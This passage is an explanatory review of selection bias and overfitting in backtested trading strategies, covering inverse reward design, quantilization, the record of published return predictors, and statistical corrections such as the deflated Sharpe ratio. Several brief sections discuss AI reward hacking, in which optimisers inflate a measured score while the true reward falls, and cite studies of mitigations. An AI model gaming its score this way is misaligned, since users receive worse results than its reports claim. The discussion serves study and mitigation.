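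Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system, using three metrics picked by experts. They fitted the weights on three-quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the rest, holding out each quarter in turn. The new combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method of combining metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric. Their formula links quality to the chance that the proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign. A quality of 0.302 corresponds to a chance of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin flip, so even a carefully chosen proxy can be a weak guide to any one decision.

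A user with a single five-year price history can't copy this method, because it needs many earlier cases with known outcomes. An investment firm might have them if it kept the backtests of several hundred strategies along with their later returns. The firm would also have to assume that new strategies resemble old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, and warn that the method may not work well in settings that change a lot over time, as most markets do. Picking a metric from past results is also itself a search. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared only a few metrics and judged them on separate data, but a firm that tried a thousand metrics on the same old strategies would probably find one that had predicted well by luck.

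### Treating the goal as evidence

The remaining possibility is to change how the agent treats the goal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that tuning a reward by trial and error may improve it only for the context in which the designer tests it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that people choose reward functions by imagining or testing particular situations, and proposes that an agent should treat the stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants, interpreted in light of those situations.

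Their model assumes that designers tend to choose goals that would have worked well in those situations:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected value, by the standard of the true goal, of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in the designer's test environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing goals. If β is zero the choice is random, and if it is large the designer nearly always picks one of the best. The agent then applies Bayes' rule:

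P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(true goal) × exp(β × V) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every goal the designer could have stated, calculated separately for each possible true goal. If two possible true goals would have led to the same behaviour in the test environment, the agent can't tell from the stated goal which one the designer meant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world. The designer wants a robot to reach a target while keeping off the grass, tests it on a map of dirt and grass, and forgets about lava. The robot then works on a map where 5% of the cells are lava. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive through them. The inverse-design robot infers that a designer who hated lava would have written the same reward, since the test map had none. It samples possible true goals and plans for the worst of them. It entered lava much less often, even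 in a harder version where it had no direct indicator of lava, although every method did worse when the robot had to classify the terrain first.

In the trading example, suppose share prices rose in most of the five years. A user who cares only about the Sharpe ratio and a user who mainly fears losing a third of their savings might both have asked for a ratio above 1.0, because the same strategies look good to both in a rising market. The agent would consider both possibilities and either prefer a strategy that does acceptably in a crash or ask the user. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) studies a variant in which the designer specifies a separate reward for each environment and the agent combines them. A trading user could similarly set one target for calm markets and another for crashes.

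But inverse reward design would do little to correct for the luck in the figure of 1.0. It assumes the designer chose the goal for its true value in the test environment, while the trading user chose it for a measured score that includes luck. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic errors to future work. Picking the best of 45 is a systematic error because it raises the target on average.

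The agent also has to know which goals the designer could have chosen. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists this set among the method's known inputs, but a trading agent doesn't know which options the user discarded. If it did, it could better model how the target arose. Luck alone reaches 1.0 in 1.3% of single trials but in 44% of searches over 45 versions, so the same target is good evidence of skill if the user tried one version and almost no evidence if the user tried 45.

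Planning for the worst case can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. A trading agent built this way would tend to reject any strategy that behaves in ways the user never tested, including better ones.

### Limiting how hard the agent selects

Quantilization leaves the stated goal as it is and weakens the search. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarized the idea in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The agent starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonable, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition. Ignoring ties at the cutoff, it is

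Q(a) = D(a) / q if action a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

where D(a) is the probability of the action under the base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If actions drawn from the base distribution have an average hidden cost of *k*, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is therefore at most *k*/*q*. With *q* = 0.1, that is ten times the base cost.

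For the trading agent, the base distribution could be the strategies a competent analyst would propose. If the agent scores 100 of them and picks at random from the top ten, its pick will average a score of about 0.86 and a true ratio of 0.14. The top scorer would average 1.24, with a true ratio of 0.21. Quantilizing reduces the overstatement from 1.03 to 0.72, but the user gets a slightly worse strategy. When the only problem is ordinary luck, taking the top scorer and discounting its score works better.

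The guarantee doesn't help much with ordinary luck either. If we count only overstatements, candidates' scores are 0.18 too high on average, so the limit on the average overstatement in the top tenth is 1.8, which is more than twice the expected score.

Quantilization does much better against rare, large errors. In the earlier example, where one candidate in a thousand has a bug, the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates has a value close to zero. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth has a 1% chance of choosing a buggy strategy, and the average value of its choice is 0.14. Picking from the top hundredth raises the chance of a bug to 10%, but it also raises the average value to 0.20.

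This protection depends on errors being rare in the base distribution. If half of an analyst's usual strategies use the misdated inflation figures, a random choice from the top tenth will probably use them too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical example. A method that could move only a limited distance from the base behaviour still reduced the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04 while the measured reward reached 0.87. Survivorship bias is similar because it can affect every candidate in the dataset.

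Carey shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can understate true performance. Without that limit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. In experiments on three simulated control tasks and games, quantilizers did better on all three than agents that maximized the stated reward. They did somewhat worse than imitation of human players on two of the tasks. On the third they did substantially better, but only when they used the top 1% of demonstrations.

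Tests of a related method found modest gains. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot controllers that generate 75 possible actions and score them. Favouring high-scoring actions without always taking the top one raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when errors made the robot's predicted response too weak. With random output noise, which is closer to luck in a backtest, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%.

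A fixed target can also weaken a quantilizer's limit on hidden costs. Only about one in five of the strategies in the agent's top tenth scores above the user's target of 1.0, so the quantilizer will usually miss it. A user who keeps rerunning it until it succeeds is in effect choosing from the top 2%, which raises the limit from ten times the base cost to about fifty times.

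## How did backtested strategies perform afterwards?

Strategies picked for their past scores should on average do worse on new data. Several groups of researchers have checked this by comparing backtests, or published claims about share returns, with later results, and nearly all found a shortfall. They disagree about how much of the shortfall was due to luck, because markets also change, and traders who learn about a pattern can eliminate it by trading on it.

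### Backtests by amateurs and banks

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The backtest Sharpe ratio accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025).

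The low R² doesn't show that the backtests contained no information, because six months is a very short test. Luck in a six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier examples, even knowing every true ratio would explain only about 2% of the variation in six-month results.

Other features of the backtests predicted later performance better, including volatility, the largest fall from a peak, and whether the algorithm hedged. A machine-learning model that combined many such features reached an R² of 0.17 on data held back from its training, and a portfolio built from its predictions significantly outperformed one built from the highest backtest Sharpe ratios. Some of this may be specific to the period. If many algorithms face the same falling market, the hedged ones will do better, and a model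 can learn this without learning which strategies are good in general.

The more backtests a user had run for a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest, as you would expect from selection bias. But users chose how many backtests to run, and those who ran the most may also have had the most complicated strategies, which could explain some of the shortfall.

A count of backtests can also miss most of the search for a strategy. The winner of Quantopian's first contest, commenting on the paper, described choosing shares by looking online for lists of the best performers during the backtest period, then tuning a single setting. The strategy did very well in the one-month contest but failed when the market declined.

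In the same discussion, two of the paper's authors defended backtests as a way to check that a strategy works as intended and to rule out ideas that plainly lose money. They preferred to judge a strategy's promise on unseen data. Those results can also mislead if the platform then picks the best performer, because among 888 independent worthless strategies, the highest Sharpe ratio over six new months would be about 4.6 on average.

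Professionals' strategies have also performed worse live than in backtests. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises a 2017 study by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez of 215 strategies that 17 investment banks promoted to clients. The strategies followed fixed rules meant to capture known sources of return, such as buying cheap shares. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower live than in the backtest. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live, when about half should have if the backtests had been unbiased and markets had stayed the same.

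Luck in the backtests could produce a fall this large. If the true ratios of the banks' candidates averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the shrinkage formula from earlier would cut a score from a 10.7-year backtest by 70%. But a less favourable market could have had the same effect, and the study can't separate the two. In the live period 65 strategies, or 30%, had negative ratios, but bad luck alone would produce about that many over 4.6 years even if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.25.

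The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. This also suggests overfitting, since every extra rule adds versions to try. Another hint is that the returns of strategies based on cheap shares moved with those of cheap shares generally in the backtests, as intended, but not in live trading.

The sample may be selective. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that Suhonen and co-authors started from a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept the 215 unique ones with enough data. If banks dropped strategies that failed early, the full set probably did worse than those 215.

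### Published predictors of stock returns

Academic finance has a longer record. Researchers have published hundreds of predictors, which are company features associated with higher share returns later, such as small size or strong recent performance. To test one, a researcher ranks companies by the feature and simulates buying the shares at one end of the ranking while betting against those at the other. The usual measure of success is the t-statistic, which is roughly the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years.

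McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. They divided each predictor's history into the original sample (27 years on average), the gap between the end of that sample and publication (just under five years), and the time since publication (13 years). Strategies based on these predictors earned an average of 0.58% a month in the original samples. McLean and Pontiff estimate that, compared with the original samples, returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication.

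The gap between the end of the sample and publication helps to roughly separate the effects of luck and trading. Luck in the original sample should vanish as soon as the sample ends, but most traders can't react to a finding until they have read about it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck and attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading on the published finding. The 26% is an upper limit because some traders see drafts, which were available on average about a year before the journal appeared.

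*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) puts the standard error of the 26% figure at about 10 percentage points, so luck could account for anywhere from none to 46% of the original return.

### Are most of the findings false?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, catalogued from 313 papers 316 factors, which are variables proposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. Journals had published about one new factor a year in the 1980s and about 18 a year by the end of the count. Harvey and colleagues estimated that 71% of the factors researchers had tried were missing from the record, which implies about 1,100 attempts. They argued that a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3.0, because with so many attempts the usual hurdle of about 2 lets through too many lucky results.

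After allowing for the missing attempts, Harvey and colleagues set the t-statistic hurdle at 4.01 to keep the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, or at 3.18 to keep false discoveries below 5% of the accepted factors. They concluded that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false".

Over five years of prices, a t-statistic hurdle of 3.0 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of only 1.34, so any strategy that meets the user's target of 1.5 would pass. In a large search, a strategy can reach 1.5 by luck alone, so a hurdle set for academic journals can't replace a count of the agent's own trials.

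In 2020, Hou, Xue and Zhang recalculated 452 anomalies (return patterns that standard theory doesn't explain) and reported that most failed to replicate. According to *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), 65% did not reach a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% did not reach 2.78, a threshold adjusted for multiple testing.

The weight the tests gave to tiny companies is part of the explanation. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) notes that both figures use value-weighted returns, where larger companies count for more, and rankings with cutoffs based on companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The original papers mostly weighted companies equally. The tiniest companies are about 61% of the total by number but only 3% by value, and anomalies are strongest among them. When Hou, Xue and Zhang weighted companies equally and dropped the New York Stock Exchange cutoffs, the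 failure rate fell from 65% to 43%.

Either weighting can be reasonable. A researcher asking whether share prices are ever predictable might count every company equally, while an investor with a lot of money can't put much of it into tiny companies. Chen and Zimmermann argue that a weaker result with larger companies reflects trading conditions and should not count as evidence that the original result was luck.

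They blame most of the remaining failures on the definition of replication, which counted an insignificant result as a failure even if the original paper hadn't found a significant one. By their count, the original papers had clearly shown statistical significance for only about 26% of the 452 strategies. Hou, Xue and Zhang had added variations of their own, including eight based on two measures of a company's risk of failure. Neither measure had been significant in this kind of test in the original papers.

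Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt 207 predictors with the original papers' methods, and 88% had t-statistics above 2. They also review Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), who found most of their versions of published predictors to be significant. However, repeating a calculation on the same data mainly tests whether the first researcher made a mistake, so a strategy that did well by luck passes as easily as a good one.

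The size of the t-statistics is stronger evidence against luck. In the same dataset, 74 predictors have t-statistics above 4, which a worthless strategy would reach about once in 16,000 attempts. Researchers would have to test around 1.2 million worthless strategies to get 74 such results by luck. That is feasible, since one group has mined over two million strategies from accounting data. But 26 predictors have t-statistics above 6, and getting even one of those by luck would take about 500 million attempts.

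Chen (2022, revised 2024), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, uses data mining to set an upper limit on the share of false findings. About 5% of worthless strategies have a t-statistic above 2 or below -2. When a computer mined 29,000 strategies without theory, 33% passed that threshold. Even if every mined strategy were worthless, luck would explain only 5 of those 33 percentage points, so at most 15% of the passing strategies are false. Chen extends this limit to published predictors by assuming that researchers who have ideas find significant results at least as often as a blind search does.

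About 38% of worthless strategies should have t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5, but only 21.5% of the mined strategies did. At most 56% of the mined strategies can therefore be worthless, which lowers the limit on false findings from 15% to 9%. The limit is higher for strategies that give more weight to larger companies, between 20% and 41% depending on the adjustment for risk.

Harvey and colleagues' numbers are close to these. Chen simulated their preferred model and found that only 9% of factors with a t-statistic above 2 had a true return of zero. Harvey and colleagues' conclusion gives a larger figure because it counts factors that fail a stricter test. Of 296 significant published factors, 158 fail the strictest test, but that doesn't show that their true returns are zero. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that in Harvey and colleagues' model, 81% of factors with t-statistics between the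 old hurdle of 1.96 and the new one of 3.0 are real.

| What the researchers counted | What counts as failure | Share failing |
|---|---|---|
| 296 significant published factors | Missing the strictest hurdle for multiple testing | 53% |
| The same 296 factors | Missing a hurdle meant to keep false discoveries below 5% | 27% |
| 452 anomalies, larger companies weighted more | t-statistic below 1.96 | 65% |
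| The same 452 anomalies, equal weights | t-statistic below 1.96 | 43% |
| 207 predictors, original methods | t-statistic below 2 | 12% |
| Published predictors with a t-statistic above 2, equal weights | True return of zero | At most 9% |

### How large is the correction?

A predictor can be real even if its true return is tiny, so Chen and Zimmermann also estimate shrinkage, the share of published returns that is due to luck. They report that this share is only 10% to 15% in the models of three independent teams, including those of Harvey and colleagues and of Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen.

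These models differ in their priors. Harvey and colleagues assume that many factors have a true return of exactly zero, while the other two teams assume that true returns vary smoothly around their average. Chen and Zimmermann think the smooth version fits better, because t-statistics from data mining don't pile up near zero. But the models give similar estimates of how common large true returns are, and those estimates largely determine the correction for predictors with high scores.

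The 10% to 15% correction is too small for a five-year backtest. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen's 13% comes from the same kind of shrinkage formula as before, applied to 35 years of data. Converted to Sharpe ratios, their estimates imply that true ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.43, and 35 years of data give a standard error of 0.17. With only five years of data, the correction for the same population would be 52%. If the true ratios also had the smaller standard deviation of 0.2 from the earlier examples, it would be 83%.

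Forecasts of when the whole stock market will do well give less reason for confidence. Chen and Zimmermann looked at 21 variables that earlier papers had used to make such forecasts in real time. In a later re-examination, only 10 had an effect in the same direction, and none was significant at the 1% level. A rule for when to own shares and when to hold cash is more like these forecasts than like a ranking of thousands of companies.

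*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) tested claims about the effects of events such as mergers and scandals. Of 305 claims that something had risen or fallen, 177 did not reproduce. A claim counted as reproduced only if the effect was in the same direction, was close to the published size and had a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) of no more than 0.10. Raising the p-value limit to 0.20 increased the success rate only from 42% to 47%. These claims aren't trading strategies, but the results show that the high replication rate for return predictors doesn't extend to all of finance.

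### Does the hurdle need to change?

In the newest work on the hurdle, *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026) conclude that the t-statistic should still be at least 3.0. They derive this lower bound without needing to know how many tests researchers ran, whereas the 2016 estimate relied on a guess at the number of missing tests. The earlier estimates were also very imprecise. Chen and Zimmermann cite a standard error of about 1.0 for them, so a hurdle of 3.0 was hard to distinguish from the one it was meant to replace.

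The 2026 paper also recommends reporting the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a finding is false given its t-statistic. An average over all findings can hide how unreliable the weaker ones are. In Chen's simulation of the 2016 model, 305 factors have a t-statistic above 2.27, and 13 of them are false. Only two of those 13 are among the 210 factors above 2.95, so the other 11 are among the 95 in between. For a user whose strategy barely passes, the relevant rate is therefore about 12%, rather than the 4% for the whole group.

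This partly answers Chen's complaint, because the local rate measures how likely a finding is to be true rather than whether it passes a test. The two sides could accept the same local rate and still disagree about the hurdle, because a journal deciding what to publish and an investor choosing among many small bets can tolerate different risks of error.

### Luck or competition?

McLean and Pontiff found several signs that investors had traded on published findings. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares that the strategies used, and short-selling increased in the shares to bet against relative to the shares to buy. Returns also fell further for predictors that were cheap to exploit. Predictors with the highest original returns declined most, but this could be because they attracted the most traders or because luck had probably raised their original returns the most.

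The timing of the decline suggests that luck explains only part of it. In Chen and Zimmermann's data, returns were about 25% lower over the first three years after the original samples ended, and about 50% lower ten years after. A predictor's return in one month is almost uncorrelated with its return a few months later, so the effect of luck in the sample would disappear soon after the sample ended rather than fade over a decade. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 percentage points of the 50% decline to luck and the rest to real changes in what the strategies earn.

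But publication may not have caused those changes. In the comparison by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann described earlier, mined predictors lost about as much of their return as published ones, although most of the mined ones had never appeared in a journal. Traders might have discovered the mined patterns independently, or exploited published patterns that overlapped with them. Cheaper trading could also have weakened both groups. Selection bias would affect both too, since researchers had picked every predictor for its good record.

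Chen and Zimmermann cite a study by Linnainmaa and Roberts in which predictors were also much weaker in the years before the original samples began. Publication can't explain this earlier weakness, because investors could not have traded on papers that would appear decades later. Luck in the original samples would explain the weakness both before and after them, but Chen and Zimmermann suggest instead that the earlier market had fewer of the small, hard-to-trade shares on which these patterns depend.

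*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a study of published anomalies, reports that the year of publication alone accounts for 30% of the variation in how far Sharpe ratios fell, and that the fall grew by five percentage points with each later year. The causes are hard to separate, because more recent predictors may have come from larger searches but also faced more traders ready to exploit them. The study's other important variables relate to overfitting. One is the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, which matches what Suhonen and co-authors found for complex strategies.

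The banks' strategies have no gap like the one before publication, because clients could invest in them from about the time the backtest ended. Competition is a less likely explanation for the Quantopian results, since users kept their code private. A strategy from a user's own agent would also start out private, although other people's agents might find the same pattern in the same data.

Later returns seldom show what went wrong with a single strategy. Suppose the agent's winner, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 in the backtest, has a ratio of 0.5 in its first year of real trading. That result is less than twice as likely with a true ratio of 0.5 as with a true ratio of 1.6. Even if many more years confirmed the lower figure, the user could not tell whether the strategy had been lucky in the backtest or had found a real pattern that then disappeared.

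## How do finance's statistical corrections work?

Collecting later returns takes years, so researchers in finance have also built corrections that can be applied to the backtest itself. Most of them compare the winning score with what luck could have produced, given the amount of data and the number of trials. They define "what luck could have produced" in different ways and can give conflicting results for the same strategy.

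### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

Take a strategy that scored 1.5 on five years of monthly returns, and suppose first that nobody tried anything else. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, proposed the probabilistic Sharpe ratio for this case. It turns a score into a confidence level that the true ratio exceeds some threshold SR*:

PSR(SR*) = Φ( (SR − SR*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1) × SR² / 4) )

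Here T is the number of returns, and SR and SR* are ratios per period, so with monthly returns a yearly ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5/√12, or 0.433. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

The top of the fraction grows with the gap between score and threshold and with the amount of data. The bottom adjusts for the shape of the returns, measured by skewness and kurtosis. A strategy that makes many small gains and a few large losses, such as selling insurance against market falls, has negative skewness. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the estimate less precise, so they lower the result.

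With normal returns and a threshold of zero, the numerator is 0.433 × √59 = 3.33 and the denominator is 1.05. The result is Φ(3.18), or 99.9%. If the returns had a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the denominator would rise to 1.29 and the result would fall to 99.5%.

The formula assumes that each month's return is independent of the month before. Funds that hold rarely traded assets often report smooth returns that break this assumption, which makes their Sharpe ratios look more certain than they are. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) derives an approximation that allows for returns that are both non-normal and serially correlated.

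### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Now suppose the same strategy was the best of 100. Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio uses the same formula but raises the threshold from zero to the expected best score of N worthless strategies. That score is K(N), from the earlier section, multiplied by the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios. If the trials' ratios differ only by luck, their standard deviation is 0.447 for five years of data, and the threshold for 100 trials is 2.53 × 0.447 = 1.13 a year, or 0.327 a month.

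The top of the fraction is now (0.433 − 0.327) × √59 = 0.82. Dividing by 1.05 gives 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is also 78%. The strategy that reached 99.9% as a single trial reaches only 78% as the best of 100, well short of the 95% analysts usually want.

This test is stricter than directly calculating the probability that luck produced the score. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies has only about a 4% chance of reaching 1.5, so the direct calculation would pass this strategy at the usual 5% level. The deflated ratio instead requires the *true* ratio to exceed 1.13, and it also allows for the full uncertainty of a single score. To reach 95%, the strategy would need to score about 1.9, which the best of 100 worthless strategies does in well under 1% of searches.

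The 78% is better treated as a measure of how far the score stands out from luck than as the probability that the true ratio exceeds the threshold. People usually describe it as that probability, but this is right only for someone who began by considering every true ratio equally likely. In the population used earlier, where true ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, a strategy that scored 1.5 has an expected true ratio of 0.25, and the chance that its true ratio exceeds the threshold of 1.13 is less than one in 100,000. López de Prado and colleagues list a closely related mistake, reading a p-value as the probability that a strategy is worthless, among five common errors in the use of Sharpe ratios.

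A deflated Sharpe ratio below 50% means that the winning strategy scored lower than the expected best score among the same number of worthless strategies. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) reports an example from pairs trading, which bets that the gap between two related share prices will close. The best of 901 policies for trading PepsiCo and Coca-Cola had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42%.

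### Haircuts

Many investors halve any backtested Sharpe ratio. In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2013) replace this rule of thumb with a "haircut" that depends on the number of tests. They convert the Sharpe ratio to a t-statistic, find its p-value, adjust it for the number of tests, and convert the result back to a Sharpe ratio.

For N independent tests, the adjusted p-value is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the p-value from a single test. This is the chance that at least one of N worthless strategies would do as well. In Harvey and Liu's example, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a t-statistic of 3.35 and a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusted for 200 tests, the p-value is 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32.

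A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years has the same t-statistic, so the same steps apply. Correcting for 100 trials raises the p-value from 0.0008 to 0.077 and lowers the Sharpe ratio to 0.79.

| Trials | Expected best from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Adjusted p-value | Haircut Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.0008 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 95% | 0.008 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 78% | 0.077 | 0.79 |
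| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The haircut ratio is the score that would have been equally significant in a single test. It is not a forecast either. In the population above, the haircut ratio of 0.79 is still about three times the expected true ratio of 0.25.

Haircuts are largest for weak results. With 50 tests, a strategy of buying shares with high earnings relative to their price lost half of its Sharpe ratio of 0.43, while one that favours low-risk shares lost only 8% of its ratio of 0.78. Harvey and Liu therefore consider the 50% rule too lenient for ratios below 0.4 and too harsh for ratios above 1.0, which lose at most 25% in their calculations. That 25% limit applies to about 20 years of data. With five years and 100 trials, a ratio of 1.5 loses 47%, so the 50% rule is nearly right for this user.

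### Any false discovery, or the rate of them?

Someone who wants to keep several strategies from a search must choose which error rate to control. The family-wise error rate is the chance of accepting even one worthless strategy. The false discovery rate is the expected share of worthless strategies among those accepted. Harvey and Liu compare three methods on six strategies, with a 5% limit.

| p-value in a single test | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli |
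|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.06 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, here six, so only the first strategy passes. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. Two strategies pass under Holm's method, which still controls the family-wise error rate.

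The third method controls the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg's original version multiplies each p-value by the number of tests divided by its rank. It works when the tests are independent or positively related. Benjamini and Yekutieli added a further factor that makes it valid under any correlation. For six tests, this factor is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6 = 2.45. Starting from the largest p-value, the method caps each adjusted value at the one below it in the table. The fourth strategy's adjusted value is 0.0135 × 6 × 2.45 / 4 = 0.0496, just under the limit, so the three above it also pass.

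The method is usually the most lenient of the three, but whether it accepts a strategy depends on the other strategies' p-values. If the fourth p-value had been 0.0137 instead of 0.0135, its adjusted value would have been 0.0503 and the method would have accepted no strategies, not even the one that passes Bonferroni's test.

Harvey and Liu recommend controlling the false discovery rate in finance. They think family-wise control suits cases like a space mission, where one faulty part can be catastrophic, while an asset manager can live with some bad strategies among many good ones. A user who plans to put all their savings into a single strategy is closer to the space mission case, because they have no good strategies to offset a bad one.

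Holm's method and the false discovery methods also need the p-values of the losing strategies. Harvey and Liu draw these from a statistical model of published stock-market factors, but an agent that keeps its losing scores can supply the real p-values.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, judge the selection process instead of the winning score. They estimate how often the in-sample winner would rank below the median candidate out of sample. Their method, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, reuses the existing backtests:

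1. Put the returns of all N trials in a table, with one column per trial and one row per date.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16, keeping the dates within each block in order.
3. List every way to choose half of the blocks. For 16 blocks there are 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the trial with the best score on the chosen half, then find its rank among all the trials on the other half.
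5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices in which that trial ranks below the median.

Each half is used once to choose a strategy and once to test it, so a fall in performance can't come from one half being an easier period. The method works with any performance statistic that can be calculated on part of the data, and requires no assumptions about how the strategies trade.

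Bailey and colleagues tried the method on their earlier search on random prices, in which the best rule scored 1.27. The estimated probability was 55%, close to the 50% expected when choosing the winner is no better than drawing at random. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the new winner scored 1.54 and the probability dropped to 13%. The method therefore distinguished between two searches with similar top scores. However, the same paper suggests rejecting models with a probability above 5%, which would have ruled out the second winner even though the pattern was real.

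A high probability can also mean that the data cover too short a period to tell the candidates apart. With 100 candidates from the population above and five years of returns, the winner on one half of the data would rank below the median on the other half about 41% of the time. Choosing the top scorer would still be the best policy in that case. If every candidate were good and about equally so, the probability would be near 50%. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this. Users should therefore look at the candidates' returns as well as their ranks.

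The result also depends on which trials go into the table. Hiding failures biases the estimate, and so does adding hopeless strategies, which make an ordinary winner look good by comparison. When a search uses each result to decide what to try next, Bailey and colleagues say the table should include only the final version from that search. An AI agent searches this way, so a run of 100 refinements would supply one column, even though the agent had 100 chances to be lucky. *What survives honest evaluation?* instead counts every refinement when it calculates the deflated Sharpe ratio, so an agent needs to record both its full history and the final version from each search.

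### White's Reality Check

The economist Halbert White's Reality Check, from 2000, accounts directly for correlation between strategies. The analyst subtracts each strategy's average advantage over a benchmark from its returns, so that no strategy has an edge, and then creates thousands of artificial histories by drawing dates at random from the real one. Every strategy gets the same dates, usually in blocks so that neighbouring days stay together. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best strategy does at least as well as the real winner did. Two nearly identical rules remain nearly identical in every history and so count as about one trial, which means the analyst doesn't have to estimate an effective number of trials.

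*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes two later methods that build on this one. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability adjusts the comparison so that it misses fewer good strategies. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise method identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark, instead of testing only the best.

### What the corrections need

All of these methods fail if trials are missing. In the first table above, a search of 1,000 trials reported as only ten gets a deflated Sharpe ratio of 95% instead of 54%. Bonferroni's method and the deflated ratio need only summary numbers, so a user could at least try a range of plausible counts. The Reality Check and the probability of backtest overfitting need every candidate's return series, which a user can't guess. When histories are incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026), a system for auditing backtests,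 reports ordinary statistics and notes that they apply only to the strategies in the study.

Correlated trials cause the opposite error. Suppose the 100 trials were ten families of ten almost identical versions. They would amount to about ten independent trials, so the threshold should be 0.70 and the deflated ratio 95% instead of 78%. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses the effective number of trials instead of the number of settings tested. Analysts often estimate it by grouping strategies whose returns move together and counting the groups. But someone has to decide how similar two strategies must be to share a group, and in this example that decision determines whether the strategy passes.

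The number of trials and the spread of their scores must also describe the same set of trials. If every pair of trials had a correlation of 0.9, their scores would be only about a third as spread out as those of independent trials, and the threshold would already be about a third as high. Reducing the number of trials as well would correct for the same correlation twice.

The spread can be hard to estimate. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, estimates it from seven variants of a rule for selling shares, because only those trials could be rerun. Other trials had also varied the rules for buying. Even if the seven trials were representative, the standard error of the estimated spread would be about 29% of its value. In the main example, a spread 29% lower would raise the deflated ratio from 78% to 93%, and one 29% higher would cut it to 53%.

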